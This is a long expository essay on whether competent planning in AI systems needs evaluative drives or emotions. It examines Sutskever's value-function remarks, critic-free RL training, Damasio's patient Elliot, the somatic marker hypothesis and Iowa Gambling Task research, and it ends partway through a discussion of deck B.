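# Does Competent Practical Reasoning Require Evaluative Drives in Artificial Agents?

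## The question and the four ways to read it

Practical reasoning ends in a choice or an action, whereas other reasoning ends in a belief. Philosophers have long asked whether intelligence alone is enough for practical reasoning, and cases of brain injury also bear on the question. Some people with damage to the front of the brain score well on intelligence tests but still make ruinous decisions. Many who have read about these patients conclude that choosing well requires a built-in sense of what is good or bad. Some extend this conclusion to artificial intelligence and infer that a machine would need something like wants of its own to plan competently.

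In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*, interviewed the machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later started the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotional processing after a stroke or accident. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. The story, which Sutskever told from memory, is based on real patients, the best known of whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot.

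Sutskever asked what such a case implies about the part emotions play in making a person a viable agent. When Patel pressed him for the machine-learning counterpart of emotion, he answered "some kind of a value function thing". A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong without playing to the end. Sutskever guesses that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution hard-coded, and that people may need this to be effective in the world. He thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple, though he grants that hunger misleads people who live among abundant food. He also used the idea to explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each move, since the teenager already has a sense of how badly the driving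 is going.

He said a model might or might not pick up the same thing from its training text. He also conceded that whatever one can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly". He thinks the more fundamental gap is that models generalise far worse than people do. His position is a claim about efficient learning, along with a conjecture about human beings. He does not claim that a planner without emotions is impossible.

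The opposing claim is that intelligence and goals are independent, so how well a system finds means does not determine which ends it has, or whether it has any. If this is right, a very capable AI could plan superbly for whoever asks without wanting anything itself.

### The terms, and a flight to Oslo

Both sides rely on a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech. Suppose a woman in Lisbon has to be in Oslo by noon on Friday. Which flight lands first is a theoretical question, answered by a belief, while which flight to book is a practical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a disagreement among philosophers about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow view it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, on a broader view in an intention, and on the broadest in the action itself. The choice of view affects how we judge the patients,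 since someone who can explain which flight is best but books none has reasoned without fault on the narrow view and failed on the other two. The broader views suit a question about agents, because the patients' trouble lies in what they do.

Valuation is any process that marks one option, state or outcome as better than another. The traveller values the direct flight above the connection if she ranks it higher, whether she used a spreadsheet or felt a pang of dread about changing planes. Her goal is the outcome that the choice serves, which is being in Oslo by noon. Someone else can easily adopt a goal for a while, as a travel agent does when he works toward hers for an afternoon and then forgets it.

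An evaluative drive is a lasting disposition to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, and it operates without an instruction. For example, a traveler who hates being late checks the timetable before anybody asks. The action-based theory of desire describes something similar. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The definition includes belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. It doesn't mention feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a related account, which defines desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action. On such accounts, an agent that felt nothing could still have drives.

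The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. A reward is a number that scores an outcome. Suppose arriving on time earns the traveller 10 points and arriving late earns 0, while buying the cheap connecting ticket subtracts 1 point and buying the direct ticket subtracts 3. If the connection gets her there on time with probability 0.7 and the direct flight with probability 0.95, the expected totals are 7 − 1 = 6 and 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, so the direct flight scores slightly higher.

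A value function extends this to every situation along the way. It gives the reward that an agent can expect to collect from a state *s* onward if it keeps to its present way of acting, *π*:

V_π(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

If she buys the connecting ticket after all, her position at take-off has a value of 7, not counting the fare she has already spent. If the first plane leaves late and her chance of making the change drops to 0.4, the value falls to 4, hours before she could miss the connecting flight. Sutskever had this kind of early warning in mind.

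The *π* in the formula is the policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. "Book the earliest direct flight under 300 euros" is a policy. A person can follow it without estimating the value of anything.

Reward and goal are easy to confuse. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the reward signal as what determines the agent's goal, so the goal is whatever the designer chose to score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes an agent that has an internal goal and computes its own reward by comparing its state with that goal. These descriptions fit different machines. A trainer can use a reward to shape a policy and then turn the reward off, and neither definition guarantees that the finished policy aims at reward, or at anything at all.

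### How language models learn, with and without a value function

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. This stage, called pre-training, teaches it a great deal about what people value, but does not score anything it does in pursuit of a goal. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a problem, a grader marks the final answer, and training makes the steps of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed attempt less likely.

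An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the critic, alongside the model as its value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, omits the critic. The model tries the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the group average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, omitting the critic frees close to half the memory of a run but requires a few extra attempts per problem, and it did not reduce DeepSeek's performance on mathematics.

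This bears out the first half of Sutskever's concession, that one can do without a value function. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second half, that doing so is slower, in *Unlocking the Critic*. They note that recent reasoning models train with no value network, and they ask what a good one would add. Their value network, or critic, trained on mathematics problems alongside a small model and learned to forecast success from unfinished attempts. At the start of an attempt, its ability to score one that would succeed above one that would fail at the same problem was near chance (50%), but it did so 84% of the time once it had seen 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. They then froze the critic and used its forecasts as the only reward. With attempts cut off at 4,096 tokens, the model did better than one trained on real grades under the same limit and used 19% fewer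 hours of computing, but the critic had first learned from roughly 560,000 graded attempts.

The concession may not hold everywhere. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that group averages are generally a poor substitute for a critic when an agent must work out which of many earlier steps led to an outcome. It also cites a finding that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value, even though its implementation has no separate value function.

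Another problem with applying any of this to the patients is that a critic is used only in training. Developers discard it afterwards, as Li and colleagues observe, and the model people use acts on its policy alone, whether or not a critic helped to shape it. The patient with the socks already had decades of learning, and he failed when he had to choose. If a language model has a counterpart to what he lost, researchers will have to look for it inside the policy.

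### Four readings of one thesis

"Competent planning needs evaluation" can mean at least four things.

Reading 1, the weakest, is that something must rank the options. The ranking can be crude, since sorting flights into acceptable and unacceptable ones already gives two ranks. A counterexample would be a planner that reliably finished long tasks even though its choices fitted no order, so that it would board a flight to Madrid as readily as one to Oslo. Such a planner is hard to imagine, because succeeding at a task already separates plans that work from plans that don't. Reading 1 is close to true by definition, and it implies very little about what a machine must have inside.

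Reading 2 also requires an internal value signal, a quantity inside the agent that tracks how good an option or situation is and that influences its choice. The traveller with her 300-euro rule satisfies reading 1 but has no such signal. Researchers can test for one in a machine by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of the system to see what it was doing. If they silenced every value signal they could find in a competent planner and its choices stayed as good as before, that would count against reading 2. Failing to find a signal at all would be weaker evidence, since it might be spread across the network in a form nobody thought to look for.

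Reading 3 introduces standing drives. Evidence against it would be an agent that plans well for any goal it is given, pursues nothing without instructions, and shows no consistent leaning across tasks. Finding drives in a capable system would not prove the reading, because the drives might contribute nothing to its planning; one would have to remove them and see the planning fail. Sutskever also called people "semi-RL agents", who chase one reward until their emotions tire them of it and then chase another. A drive in this sense determines whether anyone goes to Oslo at all, whereas a value estimate tracks how the trip is going.

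On reading 4, the agent must have emotions that it feels or that run through a body. The bodily version can be tested in ordinary ways. People whose brains receive little feedback from their bodies but who still choose well would be evidence against it. The felt version is harder to test because there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine. Anyone who grants that a chess program feels nothing already has one counterexample, though a defender can reply that chess is a closed game and that emotion is useful in messier decisions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, suggest a more tractable standard. They were responding to a paper in which the company Anthropic reported internal representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that emotions not only classify situations but also reorganise attention, speed up decisions and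 prime action. A planner that did none of this and still chose well under pressure and uncertainty would be evidence against a functional form of reading 4, but it would not settle whether experience is necessary.

The four readings are not perfectly nested, since a drive could be a habit with no internal score behind it. Still, evidence that planners must rank their options does not support the idea that they must feel.

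### Why weak evidence passes for strong

People still make that inference, partly because of human anatomy. The damage in the famous cases centres on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Two deeper structures also matter. The amygdala helps the brain learn what to fear and what to approach, and the basal ganglia are a group of nuclei involved in selecting actions and learning from reward. In the simple account given in Edge's *Caring Machines*, a popular essay from 2015, the amygdala and part of the basal ganglia respond to cues that something good or bad may follow, and the vmPFC uses their signals to choose among the options. If that is even roughly right, one injury can disturb the comparison of options, the value signal, the pull of existing desires and the feelings that go with them. If a patient then decides badly, that is evidence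 that at least one of these matters for decision-making, but the case alone can't show which.

The parts of the bundle may be separable in principle. Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution builds in high-level desires, such as caring about one's standing. A month later, in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist offered one, which he credited to the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets goals and reward signals, a division that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also describes. Marblestone says the hypothalamus and brainstem make a person flinch at a small dark thing scuttling closer. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch, and because its inputs include learned concepts, the word "spider" alone can come to trigger it. Marblestone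 admits that the proposal is speculative, but if it is right, the source of reward and the learned prediction of reward are in different tissue, and damage to one might spare the other.

Ambiguous wording also blurs the readings. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that emotion-related activity in a language model is present when the model processes an event but absent when it recalls the event, and equates this with the deficit of Damasio's patients. The finding concerns an internal signal, which is reading 2, but the comparison with the patients also brings in feeling and the body. *Caring Machines* moves from reading 1 to reading 4 in a single sentence. It argues that deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another (reading 1), and that wanting is "fundamentally emotional" (reading 4). Only the word "wanting" connects the two claims. The essay then concludes that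 machines which think but do not feel are nothing to fear, since they would remain impassive when faced with any choice. But a chess program can choose a move without feeling anything.

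## Case reports of patients who reason well and decide badly

The best-known patient behind Sutskever's story is called EVR in Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio's 1985 case report and Elliot in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), which made him famous. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, and Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, both identify EVR and Elliot as the same man, and Damasio's endnotes trace Elliot's results on a set of social reasoning tests to a paper about EVR.

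### Elliot's life and his test scores

Elliot worked in the accounts department of a home-building firm. By 32 he was its chief accountant, married with two children. At 35 he was diagnosed with a meningioma, a benign tumour that grows from the membranes around the brain. It was the size of a small orange and pressed both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Later scans showed damage to both sides, mainly in the vmPFC and worse on the right, where he had also lost white matter connections beneath the cortex. The areas that control movement and speech were intact.

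He returned to work after three months. He soon ignored his relatives' warnings and put all his savings into a business with a man the company had fired, and he went bankrupt. Later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a month after the divorce he remarried against his family's advice. That marriage lasted two years. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) adds that he then hoped to marry a socialite 14 years older than himself and have her pay for a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

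He also had trouble with small choices. He needed about two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. To pick a restaurant, he compared seating plans, menus, atmosphere and management, then drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. At the office, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. At other times he stopped sorting and spent the whole day reading one of the papers, carefully and with full understanding.

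None of this affected his test scores. His verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ was 108, and he scored 140 on a memory scale; the average on each is 100. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning, he completed all six categories in 70 sorts, which most patients with frontal damage cannot do. He could use scattered facts to make sensible guesses about questions such as how many giraffes there are in New York City. His results on a standard personality inventory were also unremarkable. One evaluator therefore attributed his troubles to psychological adjustment, and he was refused disability payments until Damasio explained that the cause was neurological.

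### How the popular story differs from the record

Sutskever correctly describes Elliot's poor financial decisions and good test scores, but he attributes the brain damage to a stroke or an accident. It was caused by a tumour and the operation to remove it. Sutskever's example of slow decision-making is choosing socks, whereas Eslinger and Damasio describe long deliberation over restaurants and small purchases.

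It also overstates what happened to his emotions. Damasio describes a calm, detached man who told the story of his own ruin like a spectator. But he was also quietly funny, and on rare occasions he got angry and quickly got over it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Patients like him may still have had some bodily response to such pictures. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, point to an early experiment in which Damasio's group measured how much patients with this kind of damage sweated at disturbing or erotic images. The patients showed no response when they looked in silence, but they responded about as much as healthy people when they described the images aloud.

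Elliot made large decisions readily, including an investment and a second marriage that everyone around him opposed. Describing him as a man who could not make up his mind is therefore a more serious distortion. Any explanation of his case has to cover his rash decisions as well as the ones he deliberated over endlessly.

Emotion also entered the explanation late. Damasio admits that he was at first so focused on Elliot's intelligence that he overlooked Elliot's flat emotions. In 1985 he and Eslinger had considered that real situations might fail to trigger Elliot's reasoning, because the premises of a real problem arrive at different times and through different senses, whereas a test puts them all into words and presents them together.

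Damasio holds that certain aspects of emotion and feeling are indispensable to rationality, and that they guide people to a point where they can use logic. A newspaper review printed in the opening pages of the paperback makes a broader claim, that with severely impaired emotions "we cannot have rationality".

### Five tests of social reasoning

In a 1991 study, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tried to find out whether Elliot had forgotten how social life works or still knew but could no longer use that knowledge. They gave him five tests and compared his results with those of healthy people.

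In the first test he had to think of ways out of an awkward situation, such as having broken a spouse's flowerpot. Damasio reports that he did as well as the controls, while Linquist and Bartol report that he did significantly better. The second test measured how often he mentioned consequences when describing what someone might do in a tempting situation, such as when a bank teller hands them too much money, and he clearly beat the controls. In the third he had to give the steps towards a goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, and he again did very well. In the fourth he looked at thirty cartoons of social scenes and picked the most likely outcome of each, and he scored in the normal range.

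The fifth test posed moral dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded Elliot's reasons for his answers on a five-stage scale of moral development. By age 36, 89% of middle-class American men are at the conventional stages (three and four), where the reasons concern other people's approval and social order, and 11% are at stage five, where they concern rights and social contracts. Elliot scored on the border between stages four and five.

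So Elliot had the knowledge and could reason with it. But as Damasio points out, only the moral dilemmas required him to choose between courses of action. He could pass the other tests with reasoning that ends in a belief. The tests also left out other people's responses, which in life change the situation after each move and call for another decision. At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

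Damasio concluded that the fault lay at or near the point of choice. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Saver and Damasio wrote that Elliot was reluctant to choose in the moral dilemmas and needed prompting. But Linquist and Bartol found that the 1985 report describes him as always answering the same kind of problem without hesitation. Nobody published a measurement of how long he took. Damasio's group later built a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, that forces a choice on every turn.

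### An alternative: failing to organise action

Damasio had two guesses about what went wrong when Elliot had to choose. Elliot's cold reasoning may have kept him from giving different options different values, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". Or his thoughts may have shifted too quickly for him to hold the options in mind until he had chosen. The first guess became the famous explanation, but the second doesn't require any failure of valuation.

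Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess supported a related idea with experiments in *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991). They studied three people with head injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three had IQs well above average but had great difficulty running their daily lives. In one test they had fifteen minutes to make some progress on each of six simple tasks, such as doing sums and naming pictures, and nobody told them when to switch. In another they went to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules. No single item was hard, but the patients were much worse than healthy people at managing the full set. Shallice and Burgess argued that the patients could form an intention but had trouble reviving it later when nothing in front of them reminded them of it.

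A person with this problem may correctly judge that buying bread matters more than looking in the next shop window, and still come home without bread. Much of Elliot's working life fits this description. He understood the documents he was sorting, but while reading one he would lose track of why he was sorting them. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that it was as if he "forgot to remember" his short- and intermediate-term goals. Another patient in Damasio's book, a New York stockbroker who lost much of both frontal lobes around 1930, played checkers well and kept planning his return to work, but never carried out even the simplest of his plans.

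The bankruptcy is harder to explain as a failure of organisation, because Elliot's friends and relatives kept warning him and he invested anyway. A failure of valuation may account for the lost savings even if disorganisation accounts for the lost afternoons, since one large injury can cause both problems.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body). When a person chooses an option that turns out badly, the result puts the body into an unpleasant state, and the brain stores the connection. When the option comes up again, or the person merely thinks of the bad outcome, the brain partly recreates that state, and this is the marker. Linquist and Bartol give the example of a girl whose mother scolds her fiercely for chasing a ball into the road. The next time a ball rolls toward traffic, she feels the alarm again and stops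 to look.

Good outcomes leave positive markers in the same way, and Damasio thinks these markers let people put up with surgery or graduate school for the sake of a later benefit. The learning builds on inborn reactions to pain and pleasure. It happens mostly in childhood and adolescence but continues throughout life. The vmPFC is suited to this role because it receives signals about the outside situation and the state of the body, and can trigger bodily changes.

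Somatic markers act before any weighing of costs and benefits. Damasio imagines a business owner who could win a valuable client, but the client is the worst enemy of the owner's best friend. To decide by reasoning alone, the owner would have to estimate profits over several years and compare them with the damage to the friendship on a common scale, which would exceed the capacity of working memory. A bad feeling about one option eliminates it or forces attention onto its dangers, and the owner can then reason about what is left. Markers also help keep the relevant possibilities in mind, so they could assist working memory as well as valuation.

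This can happen by two routes. In the "body loop", the vmPFC and the amygdala change the state of the body, for instance the heart or the gut, and the brain's body-sensing areas register the change. In the "as-if loop", the same regions act directly on the body-sensing areas, which respond as if the body had changed. Dunn and colleagues compare this to the way the brain predicts the result of a movement before the limb has moved. Damasio believes that adults come to rely more on the as-if loop as situations repeat themselves, though he leaves open how much. He also accepts that markers on either route can work without the person noticing.

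A marker that runs through the as-if loop and stays unconscious involves no bodily change and no feeling. It is a learned signal of whether an option is likely to turn out well or badly, which fits reading 2 and is close to a value function. Damasio mentions bumblebees, which learn in a few visits which colours of flower hold nectar, and he treats hidden mechanisms of this kind as the core of decision-making in animals without conscious reasoning. The gut feeling in the usual summary suggests reading 4, on which a planner needs felt or bodily emotion, but the hypothesis could be true of humans without implying that a planner has to feel anything.

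Damasio is also less sure than his reputation suggests that good decisions require somatic markers. In his central statement of the hypothesis, he writes that markers "probably increase the accuracy and efficiency" of decisions, and that a person without them would at best take far too long to decide. Sutskever conceded much the same about value functions. But Linquist and Bartol show that elsewhere Damasio and his colleagues write as if normal decisions required markers.

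If markers build up through childhood, damage in infancy should do more harm than damage in adulthood. Loring and Meador describe two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries before the age of 16 months. Both stole and were sometimes violent, and neither could hold a job. Unlike Elliot, whose brain was damaged when he was 35, they could not give the right answers to social problems even in conversation, presumably because they had never learned them. Two patients are very few, but their cases suggest that these brain regions help people to learn how to behave as well as to act on what they have learned.

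### One hypothesis or several

Colombetti argues that the somatic marker hypothesis contains two hypotheses. The general version holds that markers are preferences in bodily form, which people need in order to choose at all. Someone without them would dither endlessly, because no option would seem better than another. The specific version holds that markers make people farsighted by letting an option's long-term results influence the choice. Someone without them would act impulsively and choose whatever gave the best immediate reward.

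Elliot only partly fits each version. He dithered over restaurants, as the general version predicts, and rushed into a partnership, as the specific one predicts. But a man with no preferences should not have remarried within a month, and an impulsive man should have walked into the first restaurant. Both behaviors could be explained if he grabbed an option when something about it attracted him at once and stalled when nothing did. That explanation makes a real prediction, but it requires some of his preferences to have survived the operation.

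Linquist and Bartol divide the question further, into 38 versions of how markers might contribute to a decision. They separate decision-making into seven steps: noticing that a decision is due, thinking of options, finding the relevant factors, knowing when to stop considering them, giving each option a value, ranking the options, and acting. At each of the first six steps, markers might be necessary or merely helpful, and they might improve speed, accuracy or both, which gives 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions. At the last step, where markers would supply the motivation to act, they might again be necessary or merely helpful, which adds two more.

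Linquist and Bartol think the evidence favours a problem at the start or the end of Elliot's decision-making. He generated options and foresaw consequences at least as well as other people, so perhaps he failed to notice when a decision was due, or lacked the motivation to carry one out. They compare the first possibility to a loose wire, which sometimes fails to carry a signal and sometimes sparks for no reason. Such a fault would explain why he sometimes acted impulsively and sometimes deliberated without acting.

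Their argument is strong on whether Elliot could generate options and weaker on whether he could evaluate them. In the moral dilemmas, he had to say what somebody else ought to do, and the graders scored the quality of his reasons. Someone could do well on this even if none of his own options mattered to him, so the tests don't rule out reading 2. But they are evidence against the idea that a person needs intact feelings to work out good plans, since Elliot did so very well.

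### What a single patient can establish

Elliot's case shows that a high IQ, a good memory and a sound knowledge of social rules do not guarantee sensible decisions. One patient is enough to establish this, but studying more patients showed that he was not an anomaly. Damasio reports twelve people with similar damage, all of whom combined poor decisions with flat emotion.

But even twelve such cases cannot show that flat emotion caused the poor decisions, because the same injury may have produced both. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists several rival explanations for the social misconduct of such patients: missing somatic markers, failure to adjust when rewards change, trouble imagining what other people think, and poor access to social knowledge. Elliot's test results are evidence against the last explanation in his case, but the others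 remain possible.

McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that the lesions in such patients also cut connections to other brain regions, which makes it hard to say what the damaged area did by itself. Elliot's missing white matter is an example.

Damaged brain tissue can also do harm if it is left in place. Loring and Meador describe a patient, K. M., who fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy and a violent temper. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, although he took a different form of the test the second time. He became pleasant and popular, managed his money and served in the army. Damasio appears to cite the same man as an example of social decline after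 the accident. K. M.'s recovery shows that losing a large part of the frontal lobes need not ruin a person's life, but it does not refute Damasio, because the tissue Penfield removed was already diseased.

Doctors have also tended to see what they expected in such patients. Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his frontal lobes in 1848, is now the standard example of a personality destroyed by brain damage, but for twenty years doctors cited him as an example of a personality left intact. Loring and Meador cite a count of 14 references to him in American medical journals before 1868, when his own doctor published the details of his changed behaviour. Eleven relied on a Harvard physician who had declared him fully recovered, and none mentioned any change in his behaviour.

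To test whether two functions are separate, neuropsychologists usually look for one patient who has lost the first but kept the second, and another with the reverse pattern, a method Damasio also describes. Here they would need someone whose feelings are as flat as Elliot's but whose affairs are in good order, and someone who feels as strongly as ever but decides as badly as Elliot did. Damasio's twelve patients include neither.

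## The Iowa Gambling Task and what patients' failure on it means

In the Iowa Gambling Task, Elliot had to choose, see what the choice cost him, and choose again. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced the task in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*.

The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells her to make as much profit as she can, but doesn't tell her how the decks differ or that the game stops after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) reprints the fuller instructions that the Iowa group used later, which add that some decks are worse than others and that a player can win by avoiding the worst.

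### The pay table

Decks A and B pay $100 on every card, while C and D pay only $50. Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the schedule card by card. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows, in dollars:

| Deck | Payment on every card | Penalties, and the cards that carry them | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
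| A | 100 | 150 (card 3), 300 (card 5), 200 (card 7), 250 (card 9), 350 (card 10) | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1,250 (card 9) | −250 |
| C | 50 | 50 each time (cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10) | +250 |
| D | 50 | 250 (card 10) | +250 |

Ten cards from deck A pay $1,000, but five of them carry penalties that total $1,250. Deck B pays the same amount but has a single $1,250 penalty. Ten cards from deck C or D pay $500 and carry $250 in penalties. On average, the player loses $25 per card from A or B and gains $25 per card from C or D.

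Deck B is the most deceptive. Each of its first eight cards pays $100 with no penalty, so a player who takes them all is $800 ahead. Eight cards from D would have earned her $400, eight from C $250 and eight from A $150. The ninth card of deck B pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves her $350 down, and the tenth brings her back to $250 down. If she continues through the forty-card schedule that Chiu and Lin print, three more cards without penalties put her $50 ahead, but the fourteenth carries another $1,250 penalty. She never gets back into profit after that, and by the fortieth card she has lost $1,000.

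For the first eight cards, the evidence supports preferring deck B. Dunn and colleagues make this point against the usual scoring, which counts every card from A or B as a mistake, even early in the game when those decks are ahead. To do well, a player has to give up a deck that has been the best.

### How Elliot and similar patients played

Bechara and colleagues gave the game to 44 healthy people, to Elliot and six other patients with vmPFC damage, and to nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all four decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then drew increasingly from C and D. Elliot started the same way and made several choices from C and D, but then returned to A and B more often and more systematically. The other vmPFC patients behaved similarly. Over the whole game, the vmPFC patients took more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones,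 while the healthy players did the opposite.

The nine people with damage elsewhere played as well as the healthy group, although several of them had memory problems. Elliot played again a month later, 24 hours after that, and once more after six months. He never improved, but the healthy people who repeated the game did.

This difference is large for such a small study. Bechara and colleagues picked the seven patients because they already had a record of abnormal decisions as well as vmPFC damage. The result therefore shows that the game detects people like Elliot, but it can't be used to estimate how often vmPFC damage leads to poor play.

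Bechara and colleagues also asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties. None could work out the net result of each deck. Players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are good, and the researchers compared this to personal and social decisions, where nobody can calculate the outcome either.

### Insensitive to punishment, or to the future?

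A patient might keep choosing deck B because the $100 payments attract him too strongly, because losses don't bother him, or because he responds only to immediate prospects. There was already some evidence that losses affected the patients. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they returned to it after a few cards.

To distinguish between these explanations, the Iowa group reversed the game. Every card now cost money, and some also brought a prize. The decks that cost more per card had prizes large enough to make them profitable, while the cheaper decks lost money in the long run. A patient who didn't mind losses should be willing to draw from the expensive decks, and one who craved rewards should be drawn to their large prizes. Only a patient guided by the immediate result should choose the cheaper decks and lose money overall.

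In the reversed game, the patients chose the decks with smaller immediate penalties. The 1994 paper mentioned this as an unpublished result, and Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) reported it in full in *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions*. Bechara and colleagues also made the bad decks worse, by raising the later penalties in the original game and cutting the later prizes in the reversed one, but the patients still preferred those decks. The Iowa group called the patients' condition "myopia for the future".

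The game cannot justify that name, because nothing in it lies far in the future. The $1,250 penalty arrives as soon as the player turns the card. Dunn and colleagues cite a separate study that tested impatience more directly, by measuring how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. Patients with vmPFC damage discounted delayed rewards at a normal rate. Their sense of the future extended less far ahead than other people's, but this was associated with apathy, not impulsiveness.

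The early cards are misleading in the reversed game, as they are in the original. Chiu and Lin describe the reversed game as the same schedule with gains and losses swapped, so the reversed deck B is a good deck that has lost the player $800 after eight cards. A patient who had trouble abandoning a first impression would therefore fail both games.

### Reshuffling the decks

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this possibility. They started from reversal learning, which psychologists study with a much simpler task. A person chooses repeatedly between two cards, one that wins and one that loses. Once she reliably picks the winner, the experimenter swaps the two without telling her. Fellows and Farah had found in 2003 that people with vmPFC damage learn the first pairing normally but have trouble after the swap.

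The Iowa game contains a hidden swap of this kind, since the decks that start out ahead end up behind. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, confirmed that patients with vmPFC damage do badly on the original game. They then rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. For example, if deck B opened with its ninth card, a player would be $1,150 down after one turn and would have nothing to unlearn. The patients played as well as healthy people on the rearranged decks.

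This result is hard to explain by myopia. Decks A and B still paid twice as much per card as C and D and lost money in the long run. Patients who responded only to the immediate payment, enjoyed risk, or were indifferent to losses should have kept choosing A and B. Instead, the patients learned from the losses and acted on what they had learned. Studies of such patients involve small groups, so a modest remaining deficit could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the 1994 deficit would have been difficult to miss.

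These patients' deficit must be fairly specific. Elliot passed the Wisconsin test, which shows that he could drop a sorting rule that had stopped working. He may instead have had trouble changing his estimate of what an option was worth.

Dunn and colleagues cite a mathematical model of the patients' choices that points the same way. It suggests that the most recent outcome guides them far more than the whole history of a deck does. A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a player keeps a running estimate *V* of what a card from each deck is worth, starting at zero, and updates it after every card with net result *r*:

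V_new = V_old + α (r − V_old)

The number α determines how much the latest card counts. If α is 0.5, the estimate for deck B is almost $100 after eight cards and falls to about −$525 after the ninth. It is positive again after three more cards. After twenty cards from each deck, the estimate is about +$90 for B and −$75 for D, because D's penalty falls on the twentieth card. The plain averages at that point are −$25 for B and +$25 for D. This player goes broke even though she has an internal value for every deck and always follows it.

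The Iowa group did not accept that impaired reversal learning fully explains the patients' failure. According to Dunn and colleagues, the group replied that some patients can say which decks are bad and still choose them, and that giving up a good deck requires some kind of stop signal, which might itself be a somatic marker. Dunn and colleagues challenge the second point with evidence that reversal learning survives damage to the amygdala, one of the structures on which Damasio's hypothesis relies. But they also describe a group of people with schizophrenia who learned the original game normally, then fell to chance when the experimenters changed which decks were good. If the game measured only simple reversal learning, these people should have failed the original version too. Impaired reversal learning is the best available explanation of the vmPFC patients' scores, though other players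 may fail for other reasons.

### Healthy players also like deck B

The Iowa group assumed that a healthy player learns to avoid both bad decks, A and B. The usual score makes this difficult to check because it subtracts the total number of cards taken from A and B from the total taken from C and D. Someone who takes 40 cards from B, 40 from D and ten from each of the others scores zero, and the score doesn't show that she chose B four times as often as A.

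Lin and colleagues therefore split the game into two versions. Twenty-four healthy adults played with two copies each of decks A and C, and another 24 played with two copies each of B and D. Everyone played two games of 100 cards under the same rules. The first group soon moved to deck C, and 20 of the 24 finished the first game with a profit. The second group chose B as often as D in both games. Only three of them made a profit in the first game and seven in the second, although they had incurred the $1,250 loss about eight times on average.

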